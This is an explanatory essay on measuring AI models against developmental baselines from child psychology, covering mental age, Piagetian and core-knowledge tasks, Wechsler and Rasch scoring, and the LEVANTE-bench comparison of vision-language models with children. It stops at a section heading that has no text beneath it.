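# Using developmental psychology baselines to assess AI systems

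## What is a developmental baseline, and how did it come to be used on machines?

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested leading AI models on 388 visual puzzles that need almost no language, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the odd figure out. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7% correctly, while adults answered 94.1% correctly. In a pilot study with children, the model scored about 20% below six-year-olds.

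The comparison with six-year-olds depends on a developmental baseline, which is data on how children of known ages perform a task that researchers use as the standard for a model. Some baselines are milestones, which are abilities that most children show by a known age, such as finding a toy under a cloth. Others are age norms, each of which is the distribution of scores in a reference sample of children of one age. Age norms also show how much children of the same age differ, which matters a good deal when testing a machine.

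### How psychologists establish one

A cross-sectional study tests different children at each age, all at roughly the same time, while a longitudinal study tests the same children repeatedly as they grow. Cross-sectional studies are much quicker, but their average scores can rise smoothly with age even if every child improves suddenly, because children improve at different ages. Longitudinal data are therefore better for learning the order in which a child acquires two abilities, but they take years to collect, some families drop out, and children get practice at the test.

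*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes how Richard Held and collaborators studied depth vision by following individual infants. They put stereo glasses on the infants, showed them pairs of displays and noted which display each infant looked at longer. This produced a separate curve for each infant. Most began to prefer the display with visible depth between 10 and 20 weeks of age.

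Ten weeks is a wide range at that age, and children continue to differ as they get older. The Wechsler intelligence tests, common in American schools, set the average for each age at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two thirds of children score between 85 and 115. Half of all five-year-olds therefore score below the "level of a five-year-old", and many four-year-olds score above it.

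### Mental age and what replaced it

The practice of reading a test score as an age goes back to the psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon in Paris. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet and Simon (1905) published a scale of thirty tests in roughly rising order of difficulty. They had tried tests on children aged 2 to 12 from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums, and kept those that distinguished children whom adults considered intellectually disabled from other children. The norms came from just fifty children of average intelligence, according to EBSCO's *Stanford-Binet test*. A child's mental age was the age at which the average child got the same score.

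Norms describe the children they were drawn from. According to Macmillan's *Early and Modern Tests of Mental Abilities*, the Paris questions and norms worked poorly when Lewis Terman of Stanford University tried them on Californian schoolchildren, so he had to add new items and set new norms.

In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern turned mental age into an intelligence quotient by dividing it by actual age and multiplying by 100. With this ratio, the same lead gives a lower score at an older age. A four-year-old who is two years ahead gets 150, but a twelve-year-old gets 117. The ratio stops making sense for adults, because average scores level off while age keeps rising. A forty-year-old who scored like an average twenty-year-old would have an IQ of 50. David Wechsler, whose first test appeared in 1939, replaced the ratio with a deviation score, which measures how many standard deviations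 a person's score is above or below the average for their age.

Intelligence testing moved away from mental age long ago, but comparisons with machines brought it back. Saying that a model "performs like a six-year-old" gives it an age equivalent, the age at which the average child gets the same score as the model. This is mental age under another name. It returned because a deviation score requires the test-taker's own age, and a model has no age in the relevant sense.

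### Piaget's stages and core knowledge

Baselines also come with theories attached, since somebody has to decide which abilities are worth testing. Most AI benchmarks of this kind borrow from two. The older is that of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages:

- sensorimotor, from birth to about 2 years, when infants deal with the world through perception and movement;
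- preoperational, from 2 to 7, when children use symbols but, in Piaget's view, are mainly illogical;
- concrete operational, from 7 to 12, when they reason logically about concrete objects;
- formal operational, after 12, when they can reason about abstract propositions.

Piaget was committed more to the order of the stages than to the ages. As a textbook from Oklahoma State University summarises his theory, the stages always come in the same sequence, no child skips one, each stage incorporates the earlier ones, and the ages are only approximate.

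Piaget tied the stages to particular tasks, and much of the later dispute is about what those tasks measure. IBE-UNESCO's *Cognitive development*, a brief for educators, describes three of them. In the first, an experimenter repeatedly hides an object at place A and lets the infant find it, then hides it at place B while the infant watches. Infants up to about 12 months still reach for A. Piaget took reaching for B as the sign that an infant understands that objects continue to exist when out of sight (object permanence). Later work explains the error as a failure of inhibition, in which the infant knows about the object but, because the prefrontal cortex is immature, cannot yet suppress a reach that has just worked several times.

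In the second task, number conservation, a child sees two equal rows of tokens, and then the experimenter spreads one row out. Children under 7 tend to answer that the longer row has more. Yet studies from the 1980s found that infants already distinguish number from length, and brain recordings suggest that even adults have to suppress a "longer means more" rule during the task.

The third is class inclusion, in which a child sees eight daisies and two roses and judges whether there are more daisies or more flowers. Most children can do this at 7, yet most adults fail a problem with the same logic. Told that Linda was once a feminist activist, they judge it more likely that she is a banker and a feminist than that she is a banker. IBE-UNESCO concludes that people can make systematic errors without lacking the relevant knowledge, and that development does not progress steadily from one stage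 to the next.

The stage theory still has defenders. Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, proposes treating a stage as a category with blurred edges, which would leave room for the variation that experimenters keep finding. That may rescue stages as a description of children, but it makes them less suitable as a measuring scale, which is how some AI researchers have used them. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *CogLM*, wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions for ten Piagetian abilities, fitted a formula from scores to ages, and put OpenAI's GPT-4 at the level of a 20-year-old. Their human sample ran from age 6 to age 20. It therefore included no children in the sensorimotor stage, who are too young to read the questions, although some questions test that stage, such as whether a ball is still on the table after someone covers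 it with a cloth.

The second theory is core knowledge, the view that a basic grasp of objects, agents, number and space is present from early infancy. Spelke (2000) described a small set of separate systems, each dealing with one kind of thing and resembling systems found in many other animals. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, counted four systems and suggested a fifth. In 2024 Spelke counted six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. In this theory, the systems work automatically and unconsciously, sit between perception and explicit belief, and stay in use throughout life.

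In one of the experiments behind the theory, four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. They took the two visible ends to be parts of one connected rod if the ends moved together, but not if the rod stood still. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from how long the infants looked at what they saw after the block was removed. But it suggests that infants have a specific, limited piece of knowledge at an age when Piaget thought they had not yet constructed the concept of a permanent object.

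This disagreement matters to anyone who builds a benchmark, because the age at which an ability appears depends on the task used to test it. Infants show object permanence at about 12 months when tested by reaching, but at 3 to 4 months, the age that Chen and colleagues cite, when tested by looking. Neither figure is wrong, but benchmark builders who list only one age for object permanence have chosen a task without saying so.

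Some benchmarks draw on both Piaget's and Spelke's theories. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) test twelve abilities that they call core knowledge but arrange by Piaget's stages. They include conservation and mechanical reasoning, which are not among Spelke's six systems. Mixing the theories does not invalidate the scores, but a low score on one of the twelve abilities does not necessarily measure core knowledge in Spelke's sense.

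### From Turing's child machine to ConceptNet

The comparison between machines and children is as old as AI research. At the end of the essay that introduced the imitation game, Turing (1950) suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of simulating an adult mind directly. Turing hoped the child program would be easy to write, since a child's brain was presumably like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." An experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. The experimenter would teach partly through rewards and punishments and partly through instructions in a symbolic language. Turing had managed to teach one simple machine a few things this way, but considered the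 teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing compared a child's brain to a notebook with mostly blank pages. Core knowledge theorists such as Spelke would disagree, because they think children are born with a good deal of knowledge. But Turing was proposing a way to build a mind, and his essay offers no way to measure one against children, such as ages or norms.

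Separately, programmers began to measure their systems with tests meant for people. In 1964 Thomas Evans published a program that solved picture analogies from an intelligence test. Depending on the version, it scored from slightly below the median for American ninth-graders to slightly above the median for twelfth-graders. Little followed until the 2000s. In 2008 the roboticist Rodney Brooks used children's ages to describe goals for AI, including the language of a four-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

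In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015), Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave a machine the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, a commercially normed test for children aged 4 to about 7. Their system was ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts that volunteers had entered over the web, each as two concepts and a relation ("a fawn is a deer"). ConceptNet could not take the test directly, so the team wrote just under 500 lines of code that reduced each question to concepts in the database, looked up the facts that best matched that combination, and returned the top answer of a suitable type, such as a location for a question beginning with "where". Stellan Ohlsson, a psychologist, scored the answers using the test's guide.

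ConceptNet had a verbal IQ of 100, the average, when compared with four-year-olds. The same answers scored 88 against the norms for age 5 and 72 against those for age 7. About one five-year-old in five scores below 88 on the Wechsler scale, so the "four-year-old" result overlaps heavily with five-year-olds' scores.

The subtest scores look much less like those of a four-year-old. Each subtest has an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. ConceptNet got 13 for defining words and 13 for finding what two things have in common, but only 7 for guessing a word from clues and 7 for comprehension, which consists mostly of "why" questions. An examiner may choose, within limits, which three of the five subtests count. Depending on that choice, the same answers placed ConceptNet anywhere from the 21st to the 79th percentile of four-year-olds. The system also failed to guess "lion" from clues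 about a big yellowish-brown cat that lives in Africa and has a mane if it is male. Its five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. (This was one of the team's own practice items, since the real ones are secret.) Ohlsson and colleagues warned against concluding that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They recommended the test as an objective yardstick for comparing AI systems, a more modest use that their data support.

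Three years later the US defence research agency DARPA began a program called Machine Common Sense, and one branch of it used findings about infants and toddlers as benchmarks. Moore, Oakes and colleagues designed tests for the program, and in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* they present the work as an attempt to carry out Turing's proposal.

By then, new kinds of models were making it easier to give children's tests to machines. A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually with further training to follow instructions. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, such a model can attempt any task that can be put into words, so researchers can ask it a child's test question without writing a special program. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and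 answers in text. It can therefore attempt most of the remaining tests, because researchers who work with young children rely heavily on pictures.

### What "like a four-year-old" can mean

A claim that a model resembles children of some age can mean four different things, and each needs its own data.

Comparing a model to a child of a certain age can mean that the model's total score equals the average for that age. A score and an age norm are enough to establish this. ConceptNet's total score matched the average for four-year-olds.

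It can mean the same profile of strengths, so that the same tasks are easy or hard for the model as for the children. ConceptNet did not meet this condition. Testing it properly takes several tasks, ideally given to the same children, because otherwise a difference between two tasks may only reflect a difference between two groups of children. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used such data on six tasks from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Tasks that were harder for the children tended to be harder for the models too, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. But even the commercial models (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) resembled the children less than one random half of the children resembled the other half, apparently because models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mentally rotating shapes.

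Two test-takers can both score 60% without ever giving the same wrong answer. To compare errors, researchers need the response pattern, which is how right and wrong answers are distributed across a group of children or repeated runs of a model. Tan and colleagues ran each model at least ten times per question in English. On mathematics and sentence understanding, the smallest models' answers were distributed most like those of less able children, who were often younger, and larger models' answers were closer to those of more able children. There was no such trend on vocabulary or completing visual patterns. Many papers call this kind of match "alignment", but "human similarity" is less confusing because alignment in AI safety concerns goals and values.

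Last, the claim can be that abilities appear in a model, over its training or with increasing size, in the same order as they appear in a child. A score from one finished model cannot establish that. Li and colleagues found that the models they tested did worse on abilities that children acquire early than on those they acquire late, but this does not show which abilities the models acquired first. To determine that, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Checkpoints exist for some models, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes a study that used them to track number, language, concepts and reasoning. Tan and colleagues could not do the same for vision-language models in 2026 because they knew of no prominent family with released checkpoints.

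## How is a model measured against children, step by step?

To measure a model against children, researchers pick a task for which they have child data, adapt its items, choose a prompt, run the model several times, score its answers and compare them with the children's. The choice of prompt alone can double a model's score. LEVANTE-bench, which Tan and colleagues published in June 2026, is a convenient example because its child data, items and code are open to other researchers.

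### Choosing a task with child data

Child data come first because they take the most work to collect. A team can write questions for a model in a week, but testing a thousand children of known ages takes a network of schools and laboratories. *Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE)* (Frank, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of one such network, initiated by the Jacobs Foundation in Zürich. Research teams in different countries pursue their own questions with their own participants, but all give the same core tasks on a shared web platform and must test every child at least three times. The answers go into one public dataset.

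The designers looked for short, reliable tasks that worked across a wide age range and had no licence fee. They mostly rebuilt well-known ones. Their mental rotation task, for example, goes back to a 1971 experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler. The lack of a fee also matters for AI research, because the Wechsler items that Ohlsson and colleagues gave to ConceptNet are secret and other teams cannot freely reuse them.

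A task also has to work on children before it can serve as a baseline. *Creation and validation of the LEVANTE core tasks* covers the reliability and validity of nine tasks in 1,034 children from Colombia, Germany and Canada. According to LEVANTE, performance in the pilot data changed with age as expected, and scores related to other measures in sensible ways.

Tan and colleagues took six of these tasks, choosing ones with a simple multiple-choice format that a vision-language model could attempt:

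- mathematics, from identifying numbers to fractions, with four options;
- matrix reasoning, in which the child picks the image that completes a 3×3 pattern, with four options;
- theory of mind (working out what others believe, want or feel), with short stories and two to four options;
- mental rotation, in which one option is the original shape turned round and the other is its mirror image;
- sentence understanding, in which the child matches a sentence to one of four pictures;
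- vocabulary, in which the child matches a word to one of four pictures.

The child data contain 309,108 responses from 1,547 children: 1,020 in Colombia, who took the tasks at school, 339 in Germany, who took them at home, and 188 in Canada, who took them in a laboratory. Tan and colleagues stress the advantage of having the same children do every task, but that advantage is smaller in Colombia, where some children did only part of the set.

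Frank and colleagues warn against using the data to rank countries, because the sites recruited and tested children so differently. These differences also affect how to interpret a comparison with a model. The "average eight-year-old" in this dataset is an average over a group of children, two thirds of them Colombian, and a different mix could give a different average.

### Adapting the items

A child taking the theory of mind task listens to a story and then answers questions about it, while a model gets the text, pictures and answer options together. Tan and colleagues reworded the items to suit this format, resized every image to 512 by 512 pixels and labelled the options with letters. They dropped the number-line questions, in which a child marks where a number belongs on a line, because these have no answer options.

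Most models had to return a letter and a reason in a fixed format, from which a program extracted the letter. The SmolVLM 2 models, the smallest of which has 256 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), could not produce this format reliably, so the team let them return just a letter. Otherwise, their scores would have partly measured how well they could format an answer. The project's public code, langcog's *LEVANTE VLM Benchmark*, records the rule used to extract each answer and a confidence level for the match, so other researchers can look for right answers that the program misread.

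Adapting a children's test for a model changes the task demands, which are whatever the test requires besides the ability of interest. The model can refer back to a story that a child has to remember. But it also has to keep track of which letter belongs to which picture, while a child just taps the picture.

### Fixing the prompt

The prompt is the wording that accompanies an item, and researchers can't copy it exactly from the children's version of the test. Before the main evaluation, Tan and colleagues tried many prompts on models from several families. Some included worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Others described the model as an expert, gave hints about the task or set out the options more clearly.

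The effects were large, particularly for small models. These are some of the ranges they found:

| Task | Model | Worst prompt | Baseline prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | Qwen 0.8B | 27.9% | 29.6% | 57.0% |
| Vocabulary | Qwen 0.8B | 48.2% | 71.8% | 84.1% |
| Sentence understanding | Qwen 2B | 43.4% | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| Theory of mind | InternVL 4B | 40.5% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
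| Matrix reasoning | InternVL 2B | 17.7% | 38.0% | 41.8% |

Qwen 0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, scored lowest in mathematics when the prompt included worked examples, barely beating the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. It scored highest when the prompt told it to reason step by step, answering more than half the questions correctly.

Instructing models to reason step by step did not always improve their scores. It produced Qwen 0.8B's worst vocabulary score, because small models often used up their allotted length on reasoning and never gave a usable answer. Describing the model as an expert raised InternVL 8B's matrix reasoning score by 12.7 percentage points but lowered InternVL 2B's by 20.3.

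Tan and colleagues used one prompt for all models and chose it by how well the worst-performing model did with it. They tried eight versions of the prompt on five models and six tasks, for a total of 240 combinations. A minimal prompt that required the structured format had the best worst-model score on four of the six tasks, so they used it throughout. Giving each model its own best prompt would show more of what each model can do, but picking the best prompt after seeing the scores also selects for luck, and the children did not take the test under many different sets of instructions.

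This choice treats the models alike, but it does not show how well each could perform with a prompt that suits it. For small models in particular, a statement such as "performs like a six-year-old at mathematics" is incomplete without the prompt, and it is better to also give the range of scores over several prompts.

### Running the model repeatedly

A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and the order of the options can affect its choice. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each English item at least ten times and reordered the options between runs.

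Mental rotation shows what can happen without a correction for position. The prompt study included three models that their developers had trained specially for spatial reasoning: SpaceThinker, SpaceOm and SpatialThinker. All three scored exactly 59.0% with one of the prompts. Guessing between the two options would be expected to give 50%, but a model could score 59.0% simply by favouring one position. Once the team corrected for position by reordering the options, no prompt raised any tested model reliably above chance.

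The main evaluation covered 22 models. Nineteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: four from Google's Gemma 4 family, six from InternVL 3.5, five from Qwen 3.5, three from SmolVLM 2, and TinyLLaVA. The other three were the commercial models GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Testing several sizes from one family makes it easier to see the effect of size, because models from different developers also differ in training data and design.

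### Scores that refer to an age

The simplest score is the percentage of correct answers. Turning it into an age equivalent requires the average score of children at each age. If m(a) is the average score at age a, and a model scores s, the model's age equivalent is the age at which

m(a) = s.

Suppose six-year-olds average 50% on a task and seven-year-olds average 60%. A model that scores 55% is halfway between them, so its age equivalent is six and a half. But if ten-year-olds average 88% and twelve-year-olds 90%, each percentage point corresponds to a year, so a slight change in the prompt could shift the model's age equivalent by several years. If the average stops rising with age, one score can match several ages. LEVANTE-bench's code can produce age-equivalence reports, but the paper focuses on which questions and errors models and children have in common. There are also broader objections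 to assigning a model a single developmental age.

For a deviation score, researchers have to choose a reference age for the model. On the Wechsler scale, where the average is 100 and the standard deviation 15, the formula for a score S is

z = (S − 100) / 15.

A score of 115, for example, gives z = 1. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, applied this formula to models that took ten browser-based tests modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children. They added up the raw points on each test, converted these to scaled scores using age-based tables, combined the scaled scores into composites, and then calculated z.

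They mainly tested whether a model can imitate a child of a given age, but their results also show how much a deviation score depends on the reference age. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned 53% of the available points when prompted to act as a seven-year-old and 52% when prompted to act as a sixteen-year-old. Its overall z was 2.07 against the norms for age 7, equivalent to an IQ of 131, but 0.20 against the norms for age 16, equivalent to an IQ of 103. The z fell because the model performed about the same but was compared with children nine years older.

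The overall score of 131 also averages over extreme differences between abilities. For age 7, GPT-5.4's z was 5.33 on both verbal ability and working memory, which corresponds to a score of 180. On visual and abstract reasoning it was −2.00, a score of 70. If scores follow a normal curve, about one child in 20 million would reach 5.33. No test publisher has a reference sample large enough to include such a child, so the score of 180 can only be an extrapolation.

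These scores have a more basic problem. The real Wechsler items are protected, so Shen and colleagues wrote new ones and converted the results with established age norms. Those norms come from children who answered different questions, in person, with an examiner. The formula for z is sound, but the result is a deviation from children's performance only if the new items are as hard for children as the old ones. Checking that would require giving the new items to children.

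### The Rasch model

LEVANTE's tests are adaptive, which makes percentage scores hard to compare even between children. The computer picks each question based on the child's answers so far, so able children get harder questions and nobody spends long on questions that are far too easy or too hard. Two children can both answer 60% correctly even though one had a much harder test.

The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, deals with this by putting children and items on one scale. Each child i has an ability θᵢ and each item j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the child answers the item correctly is

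P(correct) = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ) / (1 + e^(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The probability of passing an item depends only on the difference between the child's ability and the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is one half. An item of difficulty −1 is fairly easy. A child of ability 0 is one unit above it and passes with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73. A child of ability 1 is two units above it and passes with probability 0.88. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, whatever the item.

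This basic formula gives a probability near zero for very hard items, but a child who guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore use versions with a floor at chance level. With a floor of 0.25, the child of ability 0 in the example passes with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 0.80. For mental rotation, they also let items differ in how sharply they separate more able from less able children.

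Fitting the statistical model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best account for all the answers together. Tan and colleagues could then estimate how every child would have done on every item, including those the child never saw. They averaged these estimates to get children's estimated accuracy on each task, which they could compare with the accuracy of an AI model that had answered every item.

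Scores are only as accurate as the item difficulty values used to calculate them. *When Your Ruler Is Wrong* (Xiao, 2026) describes how LEVANTE launched some adaptive tests with rough or placeholder values. The 342 mathematics items shared only 23 difficulty values, so the computer treated many unequal questions as equally hard. After collecting more data, LEVANTE recalibrated the items and recalculated the scores of 2,657 children on four tasks. Mental rotation scores moved by nearly two points on average. On a Rasch scale with no guessing floor, two points is the difference between a 50% and an 88% chance of passing an item.

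The new scores also look better. For example, the correlation between matrix reasoning scores and age rose from 0.37 to 0.50. Rescoring can't fix every problem, because some children had already answered questions that were poorly matched to them. Because children's scores can shift this much with no change in their answers, a comparison with a model needs to specify which release of the child data it used. LEVANTE-bench used release 2026.1.

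### Comparing what is hard

The first comparison is whether the tasks that are hard for children are also hard for models. Larger models were generally more accurate. They did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, and poorly on matrix reasoning and mental rotation. To set a standard for the comparison, Tan and colleagues randomly split the children into halves a thousand times and measured how closely the order of task difficulty in one half matched the other. Even the commercial models matched the children less closely than this. The standard is a sensible ceiling, since no model can be expected to match children better than children match each other. However, each correlation has only six points, one per task, so a single unusual task can change it substantially.

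Comparing items within a task gives many more data points. Tan and colleagues calculated the proportion of runs in which a model answered each item correctly, then correlated these proportions with how easy the items were for children, measured as Rasch difficulty with the sign reversed. (In the project's exported files, larger values already mean easier items.) A high correlation would mean that the model tends to fail on the same items as children.

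The correlations were mostly positive but small, and only slightly higher for larger models. The results by item type help explain why. Relative to each group's own average, children did better than models on addition and much worse on multiplication and fractions. The hardest mathematics items for models involved counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than three-dimensional ones, while models found three-dimensional shapes easier. In theory of mind, children found some kinds of question harder than others, but models did about equally well on questions about the facts of a story, a character's emotions and a character's false belief.

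Differences like these are hard to see from an age equivalent, so a teacher or an engineer who knows only that a model has the average score of an eight-year-old can't predict which sums it will get wrong.

The method doesn't work when a model makes no mistakes. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every retained mathematics item correctly, so their scores had no variation from which to calculate a correlation.

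The LEVANTE items are on GitHub, so a model's training data may contain them or close copies, a problem known as contamination. Tan and colleagues do not consider this critical because their conclusions do not centre on absolute scores. But contamination can also distort the pattern of difficulty, because a model that has memorised the answers will do as well on hard items as on easy ones.

### Comparing wrong answers

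To compare response patterns, Tan and colleagues adapted a method that several of them had introduced in an earlier benchmark of language tasks. For each item they calculated the share of children who chose each option and the share of a model's runs that produced it. They then measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If dₖ is the share of children who chose option k and mₖ is the share of the model's runs, the divergence is

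D = Σ dₖ ln(dₖ / mₖ),

where the sum runs over all the options. Identical patterns give zero, and larger values mean less human similarity. The measure weighs each option by how many children chose it, so missing a common mistake costs a model more than missing a rare one.

Imagine an item on which half the children choose the correct answer, A, and most of the others choose B, a tempting mistake. Two models each answer it ten times and are right five times:

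| | A (correct) | B | C | D | Divergence from children |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Children | 50% | 40% | 5% | 5% | |
| Model 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Model 2 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 0.43 |

The divergence distinguishes the two models where accuracy does not, because Model 1 usually makes the same mistake as the children, while Model 2 usually makes one that few children make.

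Tan and colleagues grouped the children by ability, in bands one unit wide on the Rasch scale, because more able children are given harder items. They then compared each model with each band, leaving out items that fewer than ten children in a band had answered.

In this comparison, the smallest models matched less able, often younger, children on mathematics and sentence understanding. The same trend held on theory of mind. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the fit depended more on the particular model than on its size. On mental rotation, the divergence was low and similar for all models.

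Tan and colleagues describe the result as a match between errors, but the divergence includes the correct answer as well as the wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time will tend to be closer to children who are right 90% of the time, even if their remaining errors have nothing in common. At low accuracy, a weak model and a struggling child may both be spreading guesses over the options. The result therefore doesn't show that small models make young children's mistakes for the same reasons. A stricter test would leave out the correct answers and compare only how the errors are distributed. This test would not work for mental rotation, where there are two options and so only one possible error.

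Ten runs are also few for this measure, because a single answer can change the result greatly. If a model never gives an answer that some children give, the formula divides by zero. Tan and colleagues avoided this by adding a tiny amount, 10⁻¹², to every share. But if Model 2's only B answer in the table above had been D instead, its divergence would have risen from 0.43 to about 10.5.

Even a model with exactly the children's probabilities would miss at least one of the two rare answers, C and D, in about 85% of ten-run tests. Its divergence would be about 1.2 if one was missing and about 2.4 if both were, and either score is worse than Model 2's. This noise affects all models, so averages over many items can still be informative, but it most affects models that give the same answer every time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that more precise estimates would take substantially more computation.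 Adding a larger amount, such as one imaginary answer per option, would also make the measure less noisy.

The children's pattern comes from many children each answering an item, while the model's pattern comes from one model answering it repeatedly. If half of a class firmly believes A and the other half firmly believes B, the pattern is the same as if every child chose between them by tossing a coin. A model may therefore match the class's pattern without resembling any child in it.

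### Mental rotation and the newer models

The models in LEVANTE-bench failed most clearly at mental rotation, where all of them, including the three commercial ones, scored at about chance. Tan and colleagues point out that special-purpose networks can do such tasks well, so the failure doesn't reflect a limit of computer vision in general.

Other tests suggest that the difficulty begins with quite basic perception. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to compare two images of an object and name the direction of the 15-degree turn between them. It identified only the rightward turn correctly. When the object turned downwards, the model answered that it had turned upwards because the top was visible.

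A later paper, *Spatial-IQ* (July 2026), used a different test and found that accuracy on 90-degree mental rotation ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. These figures cannot be converted into LEVANTE scores, because the questions differ and the LEVANTE children did not answer the *Spatial-IQ* questions.

As of early December 2026, no LEVANTE-bench results have been published for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its successor GPT-6 Astra, or GPT-6.2 Astra. The original evaluation included no Claude model. The near-chance scores on mental rotation therefore come from models available in the first half of 2026, and may or may not hold for current ones.

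The closest recent evidence comes from a benchmark of easy questions, such as counting the blocks in a picture. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that its 544 text and image prompts form 136 groups of four, and that a model passes a group only if it answers every prompt in it correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, did so 92.4% of the time in November 2026. This suggests that the newest models are fairly dependable on simple questions, but nobody can say what age such a score corresponds to without answers to the same questions from children of known ages.

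## Why compare models with children instead of adults or experts?

Adults are much easier to recruit than children, and professional exams come with answer keys, so researchers need a reason to use children as the standard. Advocates argue that a comparison with children is easier to interpret than an exam score, and that the methods psychologists developed for children protect against several kinds of bias.

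Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist who also works on LEVANTE, made an influential version of the case in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023). He pointed out that these models have remarkable abilities, but it is unclear what abstractions lie behind them. He asked readers to imagine first contact with an alien intelligence. A scientist might want to know whether the aliens share our concepts, understand other minds and can reason about cause and effect. Developmental psychologists have asked the same questions about children for years, so Frank suggested using their methods on models.

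This is mainly an argument for borrowing methods, and it doesn't require assigning an age to a model. In a Twitter thread that April, Frank (2023) listed some minimum standards: dozens of test items and dozens of runs, several prompts, evidence that the task measures the ability in question, a control condition, and items that are not in the training data. Frank also argued that many claims about language models rested on little more evidence than one stranger's answer to a single question about graph colouring, which would be an odd basis for deciding whether people can solve hard computing problems.

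### Ages, single abilities and order

The simplest reason to describe a model's performance as an age is that nearly everyone knows some children. In 2023, MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* asked how to make sense of a machine that "passes the bar exam but flunks preschool". Readers needed no technical background to see the puzzle. But someone who reads that a model performs like a six-year-old may also assume it has a six-year-old's memory, curiosity and grasp of everyday life, when the evidence is a score on one set of puzzles.

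The second advantage is that each children's task is designed to isolate one ability. A bar exam question requires reading, legal knowledge and reasoning, and a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark from some of the LEVANTE-bench team, describes the same problem in benchmarks with images. The reasoning questions in those benchmarks also require perception, which requires knowledge of objects.

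The collision tests that Moore and colleagues built for DARPA show how to separate such components. Two objects move either in the same depth plane, where they can collide, or in parallel planes, where they can't. The objects may be familiar from training or new, and any collision may happen in view or behind a screen. By comparing scenes that differ in only one of these respects, researchers can tell whether a system has trouble with depth, unfamiliar objects or keeping track of things it can't see. Psychologists don't always isolate an ability this well. Piaget's hiding task, for instance, seems to measure inhibition as well as knowledge of objects.

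Third, the order in which children acquire abilities suggests where to look for the cause of a model's failure. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist quoted in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, describes human learning as cumulative, with people becoming intelligent at simple things first and then at more complex ones. If children need ability A before they can acquire ability B, a researcher whose model fails at B can test it on A next.

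In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues turned twelve classic experiments into text, gave them to LaMDA, a Google language model, and scored its answers from 0 to 5. LaMDA averaged 3.92 on object permanence but only 1.64 on keeping count of objects that appeared and disappeared behind a curtain, a task five-month-olds can do. The researchers suggested that object permanence underlies the harder task, and that LaMDA did worse when it had more things to track.

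That diagnosis assumes that a model's abilities build on one another as a child's do. A model that does worse on early abilities than on late ones, like the models Li and colleagues tested, may pass B without having A. The order in which children develop abilities can suggest a diagnosis, but researchers still have to test it on the model.

All three advantages also depend on the test being hard enough. Dhole (2026) noted in *BabyReasoningBench* that most tasks from experiments with children are trivial for leading models when put into words. Researchers can't use a text test that these models pass almost perfectly to tell which of them reasons better, so they have to use harder tests or tasks with pictures. Dhole used GPT-5.2 to generate 209 multiple-choice questions based on 19 experiments with children. The questions were meant for "baby" language models, which learn from the kind and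 amount of language that a child might hear. Two of these models averaged 52% and 54%. Adult benchmarks are unsuitable for such models because the tests require wide knowledge and practice in following complex instructions.

### Observers and Clever Hans

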